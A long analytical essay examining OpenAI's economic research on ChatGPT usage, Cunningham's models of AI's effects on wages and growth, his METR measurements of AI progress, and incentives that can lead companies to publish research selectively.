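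The split between asking and doing does not match Anthropic's split between working with Claude and handing work to it. If a person revises an essay with ChatGPT over ten messages, all ten count as doing under OpenAI's definition, but under Anthropic's the person is working with the chatbot. The 40% and the 43% are therefore not two measurements of automation.

Both companies studied only their own customers, using labels they designed themselves. The economics blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) points out that OpenAI's co-authors had privileged access to the data, and praises the paper for describing its privacy measures in detail. Handa and colleagues also had privileged access at Anthropic. Economists who want to know how people use chatbots in general have to combine separate studies from different companies.

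### What counting messages leaves out

The study has no data on output, wages, hiring or job displacement, so it can't show whether workers who used ChatGPT did more work, did it better, or earned more for it. It also gives every message equal weight, so ten failed attempts to format a table count ten times as much as one question that saves a lawyer three hours.

The logs also can't show who lost work. Translation made up about 4.5% of messages, or more than 100 million a day at June 2025 volumes, but nobody can tell from the logs how many came from former customers of translation agencies and how many from people who would never have paid a translator.

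The division into work and non-work doesn't help much here, because personal use can displace paid work too. Parents who use ChatGPT instead of a tutor are sending non-work messages, as are couples who use it to draft a will. Economists call this kind of unpaid activity home production. It can make a household better off while reducing a tutor's income, and it may lower measured GDP because free help replaces paid tutoring.

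Chatterji and colleagues nonetheless concluded in their abstract that ChatGPT "provides economic value through decision support". They had some evidence for this. Use rose over time even among the earliest users, and people don't usually keep returning to something useless. Users also tended to rate the answers to their questions well. This is good evidence that people find ChatGPT valuable, but much weaker evidence that their decisions improved, because people can be happy with bad advice for a long time.

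### The paper and the announcement

Most of the abstract is descriptive, and it includes findings that a marketing department wouldn't have chosen, such as the falling share of work use, the small share of programming, and the heavier use at work among educated people in well-paid jobs. The introduction cites Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects AI to add only modestly to growth, and a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and others on how AI could gradually weaken people's influence over society. The more ambitious claims come at the end. DESIblitz quotes the authors as writing that their findings suggest ChatGPT "has a broad-based impact on the global economy", which is a large claim to base on message counts.

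OpenAI's announcement went further than the paper. The phrase "economic value" occurs once in the paper's abstract and five times in the announcement, which is little more than a page long. The company wrote that the findings supported its belief that "access to AI should be treated as a basic right". A study of who uses a product cannot establish that belief, whatever its merits. OpenAI also stated that ChatGPT "helps improve judgment and productivity", although the researchers had measured neither.

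The company also left out some findings. It reported that about 30% of use was for work and that both work and non-work use were growing, but not that work's share had fallen from 47% a year earlier. It wrote at length about closing gaps between men and women and between rich and poor countries, but didn't mention that educated, well-paid people were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. OpenAI also said that growth rates in the lowest-income countries were over four times those in the highest-income ones, but fast growth is easier from a low base. If one country goes from 1 user per 100 people to 5 and another goes from 20 to 40, the first has grown much faster but is further behind than before.

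The day after the paper came out, OpenAI held an online event with Chatterji and Deming. The host spoke about AI "boosting productivity across the world" and then introduced the paper with "speaking of boosting productivity". In 2025 OpenAI presented the popularity of asking as a sign that people valued ChatGPT most as an adviser. In *From asking to doing* (2026), it stressed a different part of the same classification and celebrated people's use of ChatGPT to get things done.

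The announcement can fairly be called advocacy. The paper's measurements are careful, but its conclusion is overconfident, which is common in economics and not by itself a sign of company pressure. Chatterji and colleagues thanked Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who later answered the team's concerns by memo, and Hannah Wong, who ran OpenAI's communications, for "help and comments". Senior people outside the research team had therefore seen at least some of the work before publication, but the acknowledgement doesn't show what they commented on or whether the paper changed as a result.

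The study's subject probably matters more than its wording. OpenAI had little to fear from a study of usage, since almost any result would have shown hundreds of millions of people finding uses for its product. A study that linked the same records to hiring and pay could have produced results much less welcome to the company. Cunningham seems to have done honest work on the usage study, but an economist on the team could do so and still come to think that OpenAI preferred research questions likely to have favorable answers.

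## How Cunningham models AI's effect on the economy

Within weeks of leaving OpenAI, Cunningham published two sets of notes on questions he thought economists were neglecting. In the first, posted on his website in September 2025, he also put off explaining his departure. The second, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, followed in October. The notes are informal and cover what customers of a language model are really buying, why official statistics may miss AI's effects, what could happen to wages, and why so few economists had tried to forecast the effects of strong AI.

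There is no evidence that OpenAI blocked any of these ideas. No reporter has tied Cunningham's parting message to a particular paper, and he hasn't said that he proposed these topics at the company or that anyone turned them down. An economist can work out most of the ideas on paper without company data, though an employee may still need permission to publish the result.

### Sharing what people already know

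For years, language models learned mainly from human-written text and people's ratings of their answers. Cunningham concluded that such a model can often match what experts know but rarely goes beyond it. He therefore treats it as a cheap store of existing answers, following writing, printing and the internet.

The September notes predict that AI will lead to more do-it-yourself work, less trade and lower returns to experience across the economy. For example, a tenant arguing with a landlord over a deposit used to have to pay a solicitor to write a letter or give up. Now she can write it herself with ChatGPT's help. The solicitor sells one fewer letter, and the solicitor's twenty years of experience writing them are worth a little less.

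In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) also predicts that people will use the models more early in their careers, when working outside their own field (such as doctors with legal questions), and in well-documented subjects rather than obscure ones. He thinks these predictions fit the data, and the usage study's large share of personal messages is at least consistent with more do-it-yourself work. The prediction about trade is less secure, because easier access to knowledge also helps people sell things. For example, a plumber who can get help with contracts and tax may leave an employer and set up alone.

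The same post includes a small model of who gains. Everyone makes the same good, but people know different recipes for it, and whoever knows the best recipe hires everyone else. Competition for workers sets the wage at what a worker could produce with the second-best recipe. Suppose there are 101 people, the best recipe yields one unit per worker, and the second-best yields half a unit. Output is 101 units. The 100 hired workers get half a unit each, and the owner of the best recipe keeps the other 51.

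If a language model teaches everyone the best recipe, output stays at 101, but each person now gets one unit and the profit disappears. If it instead finds a recipe twice as good and only the owner learns it, output doubles to 202, but the workers still get half a unit each.

Sharing knowledge leaves output unchanged in this case only because the owner could already hire everyone. Cunningham distinguishes this knowledge from the kind that is useful only in a person's own work, such as knowing enough medicine to treat your own rash. Sharing the second kind can raise output, and he thinks chatbots mostly share this kind.

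The case of the secret recipe matters more now that developers train models on real-world results, such as how fast code runs, as well as on human judgment. Cunningham expected the makers of these "knowledge-creating" models to use the discoveries in-house or license them to partners, because new knowledge is worth most when only one owner has it. So far he has been partly right. Anthropic has limited how much its Claude Fable 5 model helps people develop frontier language models, but it still sells the model widely for other work.

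### The garage door and GDP

Cunningham uses a garage door repair to show how home production can lower measured GDP. Suppose a repairer would charge $300, including a $40 part, and the owner instead buys the part and fixes the door with ChatGPT's advice. The door works just as well, but measured GDP is $260 lower because no one was paid for the repair work.

The drop in GDP may be temporary. The owner will probably spend the $260 on something else, and the repairer may fill the afternoon with another job. If so, GDP recovers but still leaves out the owner's unpaid repair. The example is therefore better evidence that GDP will understate AI's benefits than that AI will reduce GDP.

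Economists who forecast AI's effects have mostly ignored this problem. Cunningham (2025) compared fourteen forecasts in a November draft, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. By his reading, thirteen do not discuss consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it.

Other measures err in the opposite direction. Software developers report that AI agents make them five to ten times faster, but Cunningham and his METR colleague Parker Whitfill argue that such reports overestimate AI's effect on productivity, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*. For example, a developer who writes ten small programs in a day instead of one is not ten times as productive if nine of them weren't worth writing by hand. The philosopher Toby Ord criticised the pair's assumptions about how people value different outputs. Cunningham and Whitfill accepted that the assumptions were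 simple but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader ones.

### Forecasts in which AI stops improving

Cunningham's main complaint about academic forecasts was that most assume AI will not improve. He named two that, in his view, effectively extrapolate from what AI could already do. Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add about 0.06% a year to growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast about 1%.

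Acemoglu's method shows where the assumption enters. He began with an estimate that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy, which came from the exposure paper that OpenAI's own economists had co-written. He then assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by 27%, and labour is only part of total costs, productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. (This is why Cunningham's November draft gives 0.07% a year instead of 0.06%.)

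Both the 20% and the 23% depend on how capable AI is. If half of all tasks became exposed and firms could profitably automate half of those, the same calculation would give almost 3.9% over ten years, or nearly 0.4% a year. Cunningham's criticism is right, but raising the two percentages this way does not produce explosive growth. That requires a different kind of model, in which AI also speeds up research or replaces workers altogether.

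The criticism fits Aghion and Bunel less well. One of their two methods revises Acemoglu's calculation and gives a median of 0.68 percentage points a year. The other assumes that AI will raise growth as much as electricity did in 1920s Europe (1.3 points) or computers did in the United States around 2000 (0.8 points). Computers improved enormously during that period, so this method allows for a technology that gets better, but not for one that improves faster than computers did or that can do all of a person's work.

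Cunningham knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that did. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled full automation within twenty years, which raises growth to about 18% a year and eventually cuts wages by about 85%. The research group Epoch AI built a model called GATE, in which world output grows tenfold by the time automation is complete in 2034. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect the 30% annual growth that the model can produce.

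### Land, labour and computers

The September notes contain a model of wages that fits on one line:

Y = (N^ρ + (L + C)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, N is land, L is human labour and C is computers, counted by how many workers each could replace. Adding L and C together means a computer can do anything a worker can. The number ρ (rho) sets how easily work can replace land. Cunningham assumes ρ is below zero, so extra work is a poor substitute for land and output cannot grow without limit while land is fixed.

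When ρ = −1, the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ (1/N + 1/(L + C)). With 100 units of land, 100 workers and no computers, output is 50. The wage is what one more worker would add to output, which is (Y ÷ (L + C))², or 0.25. The 100 workers earn 25 in total, half of all income, and landowners get the other half.

| Computers | Output | Wage | Human labour's share | Computers' share | Land's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
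| 0 | 50 | 0.25 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 66.7 | 0.11 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 900 | 90.9 | 0.008 | 0.9% | 8.2% | 90.9% |

With 900 computers, output is 82% higher, but the wage is about 97% lower. Computer owners also do badly, because computers are so plentiful that each one brings in only as much as a worker earns. Nearly all the gain goes to landowners. A person with one unit of land as well as their own labour would see their income rise from 0.50 to about 0.83, so who benefits in the model depends on ownership.

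These results depend on ρ. If ρ were 0.5, so that work could replace land fairly easily, the same 900 computers would cut the wage by only a third, from 2 to about 1.3. The owners of computers would then take 68% of income and landowners 24%. The fixed amount of land matters even more. With ρ at its original value, if land also grew tenfold, to 1,000 units, the wage would return to 0.25.

### The case from comparative advantage

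Many economists doubt that wages would collapse because of comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they give up least to do. Suppose that in an hour a computer can produce ten units of research or teach two lessons, while a person can produce one unit of research or teach one lesson. The computer is better at both, but it gives up five units of research for each lesson it teaches, while a person gives up only one. People should therefore teach, and a school would pay them up to the value of five units of research per lesson, five times what they could produce in the same hour as researchers.

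Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has modelled a version of this for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In his model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Wages need not collapse, but labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero because computing power keeps growing while the population stays fixed.

In Cunningham's model, as in Restrepo's, a worker earns exactly what an equivalent computer earns. The models differ on how much computing is worth once it is abundant, which depends on whether production needs something people can't make more of. In Restrepo's economy, output eventually rises in proportion to computing power. In the simplest version, output is the sum of labour and computers (Y = L + C), and the wage stays at 1 regardless of the number of computers. With 100 workers and 900 computers, human labour gets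 10% of income instead of 0.9%. In Cunningham's economy, each new computer has less land to work with, so it adds less output than the last one, and human wages fall with the value of computing.

Some historical evidence supports Restrepo's side. Land was the main source of wealth in farming societies, but its share of income fell as people found ways to produce more from each acre. But those economies still needed human workers, and an economy full of machines might run short of energy or minerals much sooner. Cunningham's model seems more useful as a warning about the long run than as a guide to the next ten years. Comparative advantage implies that people will have something worth doing, but their pay might not cover their rent.

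### The call for explicit forecasts

In October 2025 Cunningham wanted economists to commit to numerical forecasts for wages, employment, land prices and incomes in different countries. He compared the situation to early 2020, when a government deciding on a lockdown needed a clear idea of what would happen without one. One suggestion he had discussed with Anna Yelikazova was to pay a couple of dozen graduate students to write five-page forecasts and give prizes for the most compelling.

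Cunningham acknowledged evidence that the effects might be small. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but little change in the economy. Investors didn't seem to expect an upheaval either. If they thought they would soon be much richer, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates should rise. He cited economists who had made this argument and noted that rates had not risen in this way.

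Cunningham's November comparison of fourteen forecasts partly supports his complaint, since five of them do not discuss employment. The growth figures range from 0.07% to 30% a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. Acemoglu's figure is an addition to productivity growth, while Epoch's is growth in total world output.

In *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft from April 2026, Cunningham defined AGI more strictly than OpenAI does, as a machine that can do every task any human can, including physical work through a robot. He then supposed that there were 100 million of these machines and that their number doubled every year. In a standard growth model, he wrote, GDP would soon roughly double every year as well.

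Cunningham's draft contains at least one error. He assumed that labour receives two-thirds of income and wrote that doubling the labour supply would raise GDP by a third. The usual formula gives an increase of 59%, even before anyone builds more factories, so the error makes his case look weaker than it is.

He also answered the objection that businesses take decades to adopt new technology. If possible output doubles every year for five years, it reaches 32 times its starting level. Even if businesses close only 3.5% of the gap between actual and possible output each year, they would then add more in one year than the whole economy produced at the start. He answered the objection that some human step will always hold production back by saying that a machine that needs the human step isn't AGI as he defined it. This is logically sound, but it shifts the disagreement to whether and when AGI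 in that sense will exist, which he deliberately left aside.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with his land model. Cunningham conceded that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth, but did not estimate when. In the September model with ρ = −1 and 100 units of land, output can never exceed 100, so an economy that starts at 50 could double only once.

Cunningham was puzzled that experts who imagined very capable AI still predicted modest growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that the median respondent in each group, from academic economists to AI company staff, expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%. As Cunningham read the survey, the experts thought rapid AI progress would add only about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth compared with slow progress. Some people told him that the average was low because AGI could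 also wreck the economy. He replied that the most pessimistic forecasts should then be lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, but they were higher.

Cunningham wrote in the draft that he used to argue at OpenAI that the value of artificial labour could be judged from the demand for online workers, which "doesn't seem enormous". He now thinks this demand is small because of the quality of the labour on offer, since many well-paid people can plainly do their jobs over the internet. His earlier view was reassuring, at least on this point, and he wrote that he hadn't taken AGI literally "until recently". Because his views have changed, the draft is poor evidence of what he might have wanted to publish in 2025.

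Other economists have since built explicit models too. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic, offers a way to compare economic futures under different expectations about AI. Cunningham, Restrepo and Acemoglu were among those who commented on an earlier version.

### Measuring AI at METR

At METR, Cunningham has mostly worked on how capable AI is and how quickly it might improve, which he thought the forecasts left out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples, which easily clears the low branches but can't reach the high ones. This would explain why an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget doesn't do twice as well when someone runs it twice, since the first run has already made the easy improvements.

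In July 2026 they and two colleagues turned the idea into a measurement called the "expenditure horizon" (METR, 2026), the budget at which a person becomes better value than an AI agent. They tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 of labour.

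The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000, so even the best were worth at most about twenty hours of a skilled person's time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1's apparent gains disappeared when the researchers retested their work, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The estimate of human costs is rough, newer models have since come out, and the test measured agents working alone, not alongside people. Three days later, METR (2026) published Cunningham's survey of other ways to compare agents with people. He warned that many such methods, including this one, stop working once agents beat people at every budget.

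In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues addressed the assumption Cunningham had criticised in Acemoglu's work by modelling how AI could speed up its own development. They measured each link in the process by its elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause rises by 1%. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the search. If the elasticities of these two effects add up to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating even with no extra researchers or computers.

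Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.5. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms by 0.8%, the second effect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total is 0.9, so progress gradually slows. If AI became more useful to researchers and the 0.8 rose to 1.2, the total would be 1.1, so progress would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated from the available data that acceleration in AI progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise in a common index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9% per point, though they thought it was rising. That estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are not very reliable. To improve it, they asked AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms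 are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

Even a strong feedback loop might have little effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" progress, in which AI gets better at improving AI, from "broad" progress at other valuable work. A company could make narrow progress without much broad progress, and GDP would hardly change.

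In October 2025 Cunningham named faster improvement in long-running measures of efficiency as his favorite sign that AI was becoming useful. He and Nate Rush looked for it in an August 2026 note for METR. Discoveries of software security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Progress in mathematics had sped up somewhat, though they found this harder to measure. AI had helped settle three problems from well-known lists that year, including the Jacobian conjecture, but they considered this weak evidence.

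They found no clear acceleration in seven measures of progress in algorithms, including chess software, file compression and the NanoGPT contest. This was the category closest to AI research, and the result surprised them because companies had announced so many successes. They suggested several explanations, including differences in how much people spend on each kind of problem and the possibility that AI companies are finding better algorithms at an increasing rate but keeping them private. Public data can't rule out the latter.

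## How a finding gets from OpenAI's economists to the public

Before the public reads a finding by OpenAI's economists, someone has chosen the question, approved the data, reviewed the draft and decided how to announce it. The best documents on these decisions are the terms OpenAI wrote in 2026 for outside academics who use its data. The company doesn't appear to have published such terms for its own staff. The evidence about how staff research is handled comes from one former manager who wrote under his own name and from people who spoke to WIRED anonymously.

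### Choosing the question

WIRED reported in December 2025 that Aaron Chatterji, the chief economist, answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose department deals with governments and public policy. Lehane still had that post in November 2026, when Politico published his memo on the 2028 presidential election. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a plainly political memo, in which Lehane cites his own polling on AI and sets out five questions for candidates on subjects including jobs and affordability. He also warns that backing a ban on new data centres could become the equivalent of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq.

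Chatterji was still chief economist in August 2026, according to *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026), a German article about his search for new staff. No one seems to have reported whether he still answers to Lehane.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*, reports that Lehane also took over communications after Hannah Wong left in January 2026, and that Jill Hazelbaker, Uber's president, would take charge of them in early December and report to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If Chatterji's reporting line didn't change, Lehane was responsible for the company's economists, its political case and its press statements for most of the year. Cunningham had already left when Lehane took over communications, so this overlap can't have been part of his complaint.

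The reporting line is a reason to worry about interference, but it isn't evidence of it. A chief economist has to report to someone, and anyone senior enough will have an interest in the results. Still, an executive who has to win political arguments benefits more from some findings than from others, and his staff can tell which ones even if he never forbids anything.

OpenAI's clearest list of questions it wants answered is in its June 2026 call for proposals for the Economic Research Exchange, which pays outside academics to work with its data. The first of the ten subjects was the labour market, including which occupations AI is displacing workers from. Others included who is failing to benefit from AI, and whether AI concentrates markets and makes firms dependent on one platform, which could be an awkward question for a company that runs such a platform. The list is fair, but it came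 out six months after WIRED's article and may partly be a response to it. Outsiders also can't see which proposals OpenAI turned down.

A company's choice of research questions can skew the public record even if it publishes every result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study of how people use ChatGPT has a 90% chance of producing a result OpenAI likes, and a study of job losses has a 40% chance. Five studies of each kind would average 6.5 welcome results out of ten, while nine usage studies and one study of job losses would average 8.5.

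### Getting the data

An academic applying to the Exchange must say which approved measure of ChatGPT use the project needs and list the analyses and outputs that are out of scope. The academic or a research assistant must then do the hands-on work, because OpenAI's economists won't pull custom data for each project.

That last rule is good for independence, since OpenAI's staff don't produce the visitors' numbers. But visitors can only ask for measures that OpenAI has already approved. If the company's records contain a better sign of displacement that nobody has submitted for approval, an outsider can't find out.

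OpenAI's own economists can presumably see more data, and none of the published reporting on Cunningham claims that anyone refused them access. Privacy rules limit them too, as in the usage study. These rules protect users, but they hinder research on displacement more than research on usage. An ideal study of displacement would link each person's chats to their pay over several years, which is close to the most intrusive thing the company could do with its records. If OpenAI publishes no such study, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting its users or itself.

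### Review before release

OpenAI promises academics in the Exchange "independence in study design and analysis". The academics must also share intermediate findings with the economic research team and send anything they want to publish through an agreed review path. The company says this coordination is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

The first three are ordinary, and a bank or hospital that shared its records would insist on much the same. The fourth is vague enough to allow very different requests. A reviewer might reasonably ask for a paragraph on new kinds of work next to an estimate of lost jobs, or might want to hold the estimate back until a second study on new kinds of work was ready, which could take a year.

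The call for proposals doesn't explain who conducts the review, how long it may take, or whether OpenAI can stop a paper its author wants to publish. It describes all its terms as preliminary and leaves binding obligations to a later contract. Each project must produce at least one written output, but a memo counts, so a project could meet its obligations with a document that only OpenAI reads. OpenAI (2026) promised "credible, independent evidence" when it launched the programme, but whether it delivers that will depend mostly on contracts the public hasn't seen.

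The only first-hand account of how this works for staff comes from Miles Brundage, who oversaw the economists until October 2024. In his farewell post, he confirmed that OpenAI had a formal publication review policy, which had gone through several versions, and said he hadn't always agreed with how the company applied it. He found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about because OpenAI's work was "reviewed from so many different angles", and he blamed much of this difficulty on the company's prominence.

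Brundage complained about the burden of review. He didn't write that reviewers treated bad news more harshly than good news, though a heavy process can have that effect by itself. If five departments have to approve each paper, most of them will find more to object to in a paper on job losses than in one on recipes and homework. He was also describing the system before Chatterji took over the economists.

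Fortune (2024) connected Brundage's complaint to an earlier dispute, in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Altman had therefore objected to at least one publication because of its content. But Toner had a duty to the company as a director, and her paper was not about economics.

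The direct allegation of selective publication comes from WIRED's article, in which two of four anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to release work on harms such as job displacement and preferred to publish favourable findings. An outside economist, also unnamed, made a similar claim. They may well be right, but no published account of their claims identifies a paper that OpenAI held back, describes its result, or names the person who made the decision.

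### Framing and release

OpenAI's economic findings now reach the public in several ways, some of which leave more room for selective reporting than others. The usage study came out as a working paper, along with a company announcement that made larger claims than the paper did. Anyone who read both could see the difference, but when the company publishes a report without a separate paper, readers have less to compare it with.

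OpenAI Signals, a set of public dashboards and downloadable figures on ChatGPT use, probably gives the company less room to choose which findings to publish than any other route. OpenAI has committed to updating it every quarter, so outside economists would notice if the company dropped a measure that had turned unflattering. However, OpenAI chose the original measures, and they cover only ChatGPT use.

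Staff can also write essays. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI launched a section of its website called *Intelligence Age*, which listed two essays by the end of October. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski ask, among other things, whether AI will widen differences in pay, and state that the views are theirs and not the company's. The section gives employees somewhere to publish an argument that OpenAI doesn't want to endorse. But it is still OpenAI's website, and the company doesn't explain in the essay's note who decides what is published there.

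Findings also reach the public through Chatterji's speeches, though the press can change the meaning of what he says. At the central bankers' forum in Portugal in mid-2026, he said that the mass job losses people feared had not happened so far, and that he wanted to give people better advice than blind optimism or pessimism. 杨 reported both remarks under a headline that asked whether AI would cause unemployment and gave the OpenAI economist's answer as "No!"

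### The case for the company

According to WIRED, strategy chief Jason Kwon answered the team's concerns in a memo, writing that OpenAI should "build the solutions" to problems with AI as well as raise them. He argued that people expect OpenAI to take responsibility for what happens because it puts AI into the world as well as studying it, but he did not declare hard subjects off limits.

There are good reasons for this. A university economist who estimates that AI will eliminate a tenth of call-centre jobs can publish the number and start her next paper. If the company that sells the software publishes the same number, readers will reasonably ask what the company plans to do for the workers. A wrong estimate could also do damage, because employers might treat a figure from OpenAI as inside information and stop hiring.

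The company has sometimes published a warning and a remedy together. On 29 June 2026 it released a report on jobs in the European Union, which put about 14% of them in a category with relatively high near-term potential for automation. 观察者网's *OpenAI首席经济学家：欧洲就业问题没有“一刀切”答案* (2026) reports that on the same day Chatterji called for each country to prepare its own plan and for governments to fund experiments on what helps workers. Earlier that month OpenAI (2026) had published a policy agenda from Global Affairs, Lehane's department, with a section on the "workforce and economic transition".

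Kwon's argument is much weaker if OpenAI must have a solution before it publishes a problem. The hardest problems take longest to solve, so a company that waited for remedies would publish its most important warnings last. Governments and unions could work on remedies in the meantime, but only if they knew about the problem. Kwon didn't propose waiting in any passage WIRED is known to have quoted, but a cautious manager could still read the memo that way.

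OpenAI's spokesperson instead told WIRED that the company had expanded the scope of its economic research since hiring Chatterji. It has added people since then, including the three part-time professors it now lists. But the reply doesn't address the allegation, because a team can study more subjects and still hold back results its employer dislikes.

Quality control is a stronger defence. Many draft papers are wrong or inconclusive, and OpenAI promises in its call for proposals not to make public claims "without credible measurement". But it is hard to apply the same standard to good and bad news. If a reviewer accepted the company's untested 2025 claim that ChatGPT improves judgment and productivity, but demanded proof of cause and effect from a study of job losses, the quality rule would filter papers by their results, perhaps without the reviewer realising it.

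Zoë Hitzig has come closest to making Cunningham's reported complaint under her own name. In her resignation essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I’d joined to help answer". She had worked there for two years on how the company built and priced its models and on its early safety policies.

The parallel is only partial, since she resigned over advertising and did not claim in her essay that OpenAI withheld economic research. She feared that ads would give the company a growing incentive to exploit what people had confided to ChatGPT. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's published principles but worried about later ones.

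She also proposed solutions, as Kwon wanted. One was to charge businesses extra when they use AI for work employees used to do, and use the money to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. Another was a binding structure with independent oversight of how the company uses personal data, in place of what she called "a blog post of principles". Similarly, OpenAI's promise of independence to outside academics appears in a document whose terms the company can change, and nobody outside the company is responsible for enforcing it.

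### How accurate papers can add up to a misleading record

Suppose OpenAI's economists finish ten equally good studies, five favourable to AI and five unfavourable. The company releases all five favourable studies and two of the unfavourable ones. Favourable studies then make up 71% of the published papers, compared with 50% of all the studies. A journal referee who checked all seven papers would find nothing wrong, because each one is accurate.

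A reader who knew the release rates could correct for them. If the company publishes 40% of its unfavourable studies, two published ones imply that five exist. But nobody outside knows the rates, so a reader who suspects selection can't tell how far to adjust. A company that published everything and happened to get five good results out of seven would have the same public record.

Delaying unfavourable studies does similar damage for a while. If the team finished one favourable and one unfavourable study every quarter, and published the first at once but the second only after a year in review, 67% of its published papers would be favourable after two years (eight of twelve) and 56% after five. A year's delay would hardly matter in most of economics, but a paper about the job effects of a 2025 model is of limited help to a government in late 2026.

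### Why silence is hard to read

Economic theory suggests that selective publication is likely to fail. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove their product's quality will often reveal it even when it is poor, because buyers assume the worst about sellers who stay silent.

Suppose, for example, everyone knows that OpenAI has finished a study that scores AI's effect on jobs from 0 (terrible) to 100 (excellent), and that every score is equally likely. If outsiders responded to silence by guessing 50, OpenAI would publish any score above 50. Silence would then mean a score between 0 and 50, so outsiders would guess 25, and OpenAI would publish any score above 25. Their guess would keep halving in this way, and OpenAI would end up publishing every score except zero.

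The argument depends on outsiders knowing that the study exists. In 1985, Ronald Dye worked out what can happen when they don't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that OpenAI never did the study. Silence may then be innocent, so outsiders have no reason to assume the worst. The company does best by hiding any score below about 41, which is also what outsiders should guess when they hear nothing. That guess is a weighted average of two possibilities. Given silence, there is about a 71% chance that no study was done, in which case the best guess is 50, and a 29% chance that the company is hiding a score, which would average about 21.

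A company with a score of 5 can therefore stay silent, and outsiders will assume its score is 41. If outsiders were 90% sure that the study existed, the company would hide only scores below 24. A public list of studies in progress would help even without results, because outsiders would be more suspicious of silence.

For the Exchange, OpenAI has named the academics in the first group and said it planned for medium-term projects to last six to twelve months. If one of those academics has published nothing by the end of 2027, a journalist can ask why, though the non-disclosure agreement that participants sign may limit the answer. OpenAI has published no such list for its own economists, so the public record doesn't show whether Cunningham and his colleagues had any unpublished studies of job losses when he left.

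The theory also doesn't quite fit here because it assumes that outsiders are paying attention and that the company could publish at little risk if it wanted to. Most people who use ChatGPT have never heard of the economic research team, and a study that might expose users' private lives is risky to release whatever it found.

### How much a resignation adds

When people can't see which papers went unpublished, they look for other signs, such as an economist leaving. Bayes' rule shows how much an exit should change someone's mind. The odds that OpenAI was suppressing unwelcome findings, as judged before the exit, are multiplied by how many times more likely the exit would be if it was suppressing them than if it wasn't.

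In another invented example, 100 of 200 companies with economists suppress findings. If 30 of those companies and 10 of the others each lose a prominent economist in a given year, 30 of the 40 exits, or 75%, are from companies that suppress findings. An exit is three times as likely at those companies, so it raises the odds that a company suppresses findings from even to 3 to 1. If 20 of the other companies lose an economist instead of 10, an exit is only 1.5 times as likely under suppression, and the share falls to 30 of 50, or 60%.

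The lower figure seems closer for Cunningham's exit alone, because METR offered him work he wanted to do, and economists often change jobs for such reasons. His reported parting message justifies a larger ratio, since someone merely moving to a better job is less likely to warn colleagues about advocacy. But its exact wording is second-hand, and an economist might write the same thing at a company that published all its results and promoted them with upbeat press releases.

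The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. Someone who put the chance of suppression at one in five would raise it to 43% after an exit that was three times as likely under suppression as without it. The second reported departure from the team doesn't justify multiplying the odds by three again, which would take a reader who began at even odds to 90%. The two people worked in the same place at about the same time, so an unpopular manager or a reorganisation could account for both exits, and the explanations for both came from the same four sources.

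### How far readers discount company research

Readers who can't tell whether a company selects its findings may trust all of them less. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, using a survey of academic economists and 1,500 members of the American public. They described an imaginary paper's finding, asked people how much they believed it, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how that changed their trust. Trust fell by 28% on average.

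Two of the examples closely resemble OpenAI's position. One paper used either government or industry data to study whether a ride-sharing company had made a city better off. The other used a credit card company's data to study a digital payments platform, and the card company had either kept or given up the right to review the paper before release.

| What people learned about the paper | Average change in trust |
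|---|---|
| The data were public | +4% |
| The data were private and the result was unfavourable to the industry | −13% |
| The data were private and the result was favourable | −27% |
| The company had given up its right to review the paper | +12% |
| The company had kept its right to review the paper | −52% |

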